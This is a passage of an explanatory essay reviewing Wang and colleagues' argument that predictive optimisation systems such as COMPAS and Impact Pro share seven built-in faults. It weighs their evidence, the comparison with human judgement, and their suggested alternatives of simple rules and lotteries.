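4. The faults arise from steps involved in building any such system, and technical changes can't remove them without losing what made the approach attractive.
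5. A new system should therefore count as illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise.

The seven faults, with examples mostly from the paper, are:

| Fault | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so extra teaching won't help |
| The target doesn't match the construct | Arrests stand for crime |
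| The training data come from a different population | Some places use a bail tool although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two features does almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS gives more false alarms for Black defendants |
| People can't effectively appeal | Defendants can't correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
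| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement |

To support the third and fourth premises, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and Impact Pro, the health-cost tool. They found some evidence of all seven faults in all eight systems, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was partial or circumstantial, sometimes because it came from a similar system. They say this is often because developers are secretive. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more openness, but it doesn't establish that a particular system has a particular fault.

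The fourth premise is the hardest to accept in full. The child-protection tool in Colorado had a poor target, yet children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see its scores. The teams could disregard the scores, so this case weakens the argument less than a success for fully automated decisions would. Even so, a system can have several of the seven faults and still do some good.

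People who decide without a model share many of these faults. A judge also sees arrests rather than crimes, can't know who will come back to court, and may make different mistakes about different groups. These faults are harder to inspect in a person. Researchers could retrain the health-cost model on a different label and see whose places changed, but they can't do that with a doctor. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that a formal target makes discrimination easier to see, but they argue that people can keep discussing what is fair, while a model applies one answer to everyone.

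The comparison with human judgement is a strong objection to replacing a model with a judge's unaided intuition, but a weaker one to replacing it with simple published rules, which anyone can inspect. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. It also matters whether somebody has to make the decision anyway. A court must either release or detain each defendant, so it needs to know which method does less harm. Wisconsin didn't have to give schoolchildren risk labels, so it seems reasonable to ask the state for evidence of a benefit first.

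Wang and colleagues expect more proof from governments than from private firms, and more where the consequences are severe, people have little choice or the system imposes a burden. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify. They also accept that a faulty system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. An organisation could use a simpler model and test whether its decisions help people, or return to published categories, such as those used for COVID-19 vaccine eligibility. It could also try to make the resource less scarce. Where that isn't possible, it could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they think this may be unsuitable for bail.

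A lottery would give Ana, Ben and Cara an equal chance of the college place if all three qualified. The college would still have to set the minimum standard, but it would no longer have to decide whether Ana's grades count for more than Cara's tutoring.
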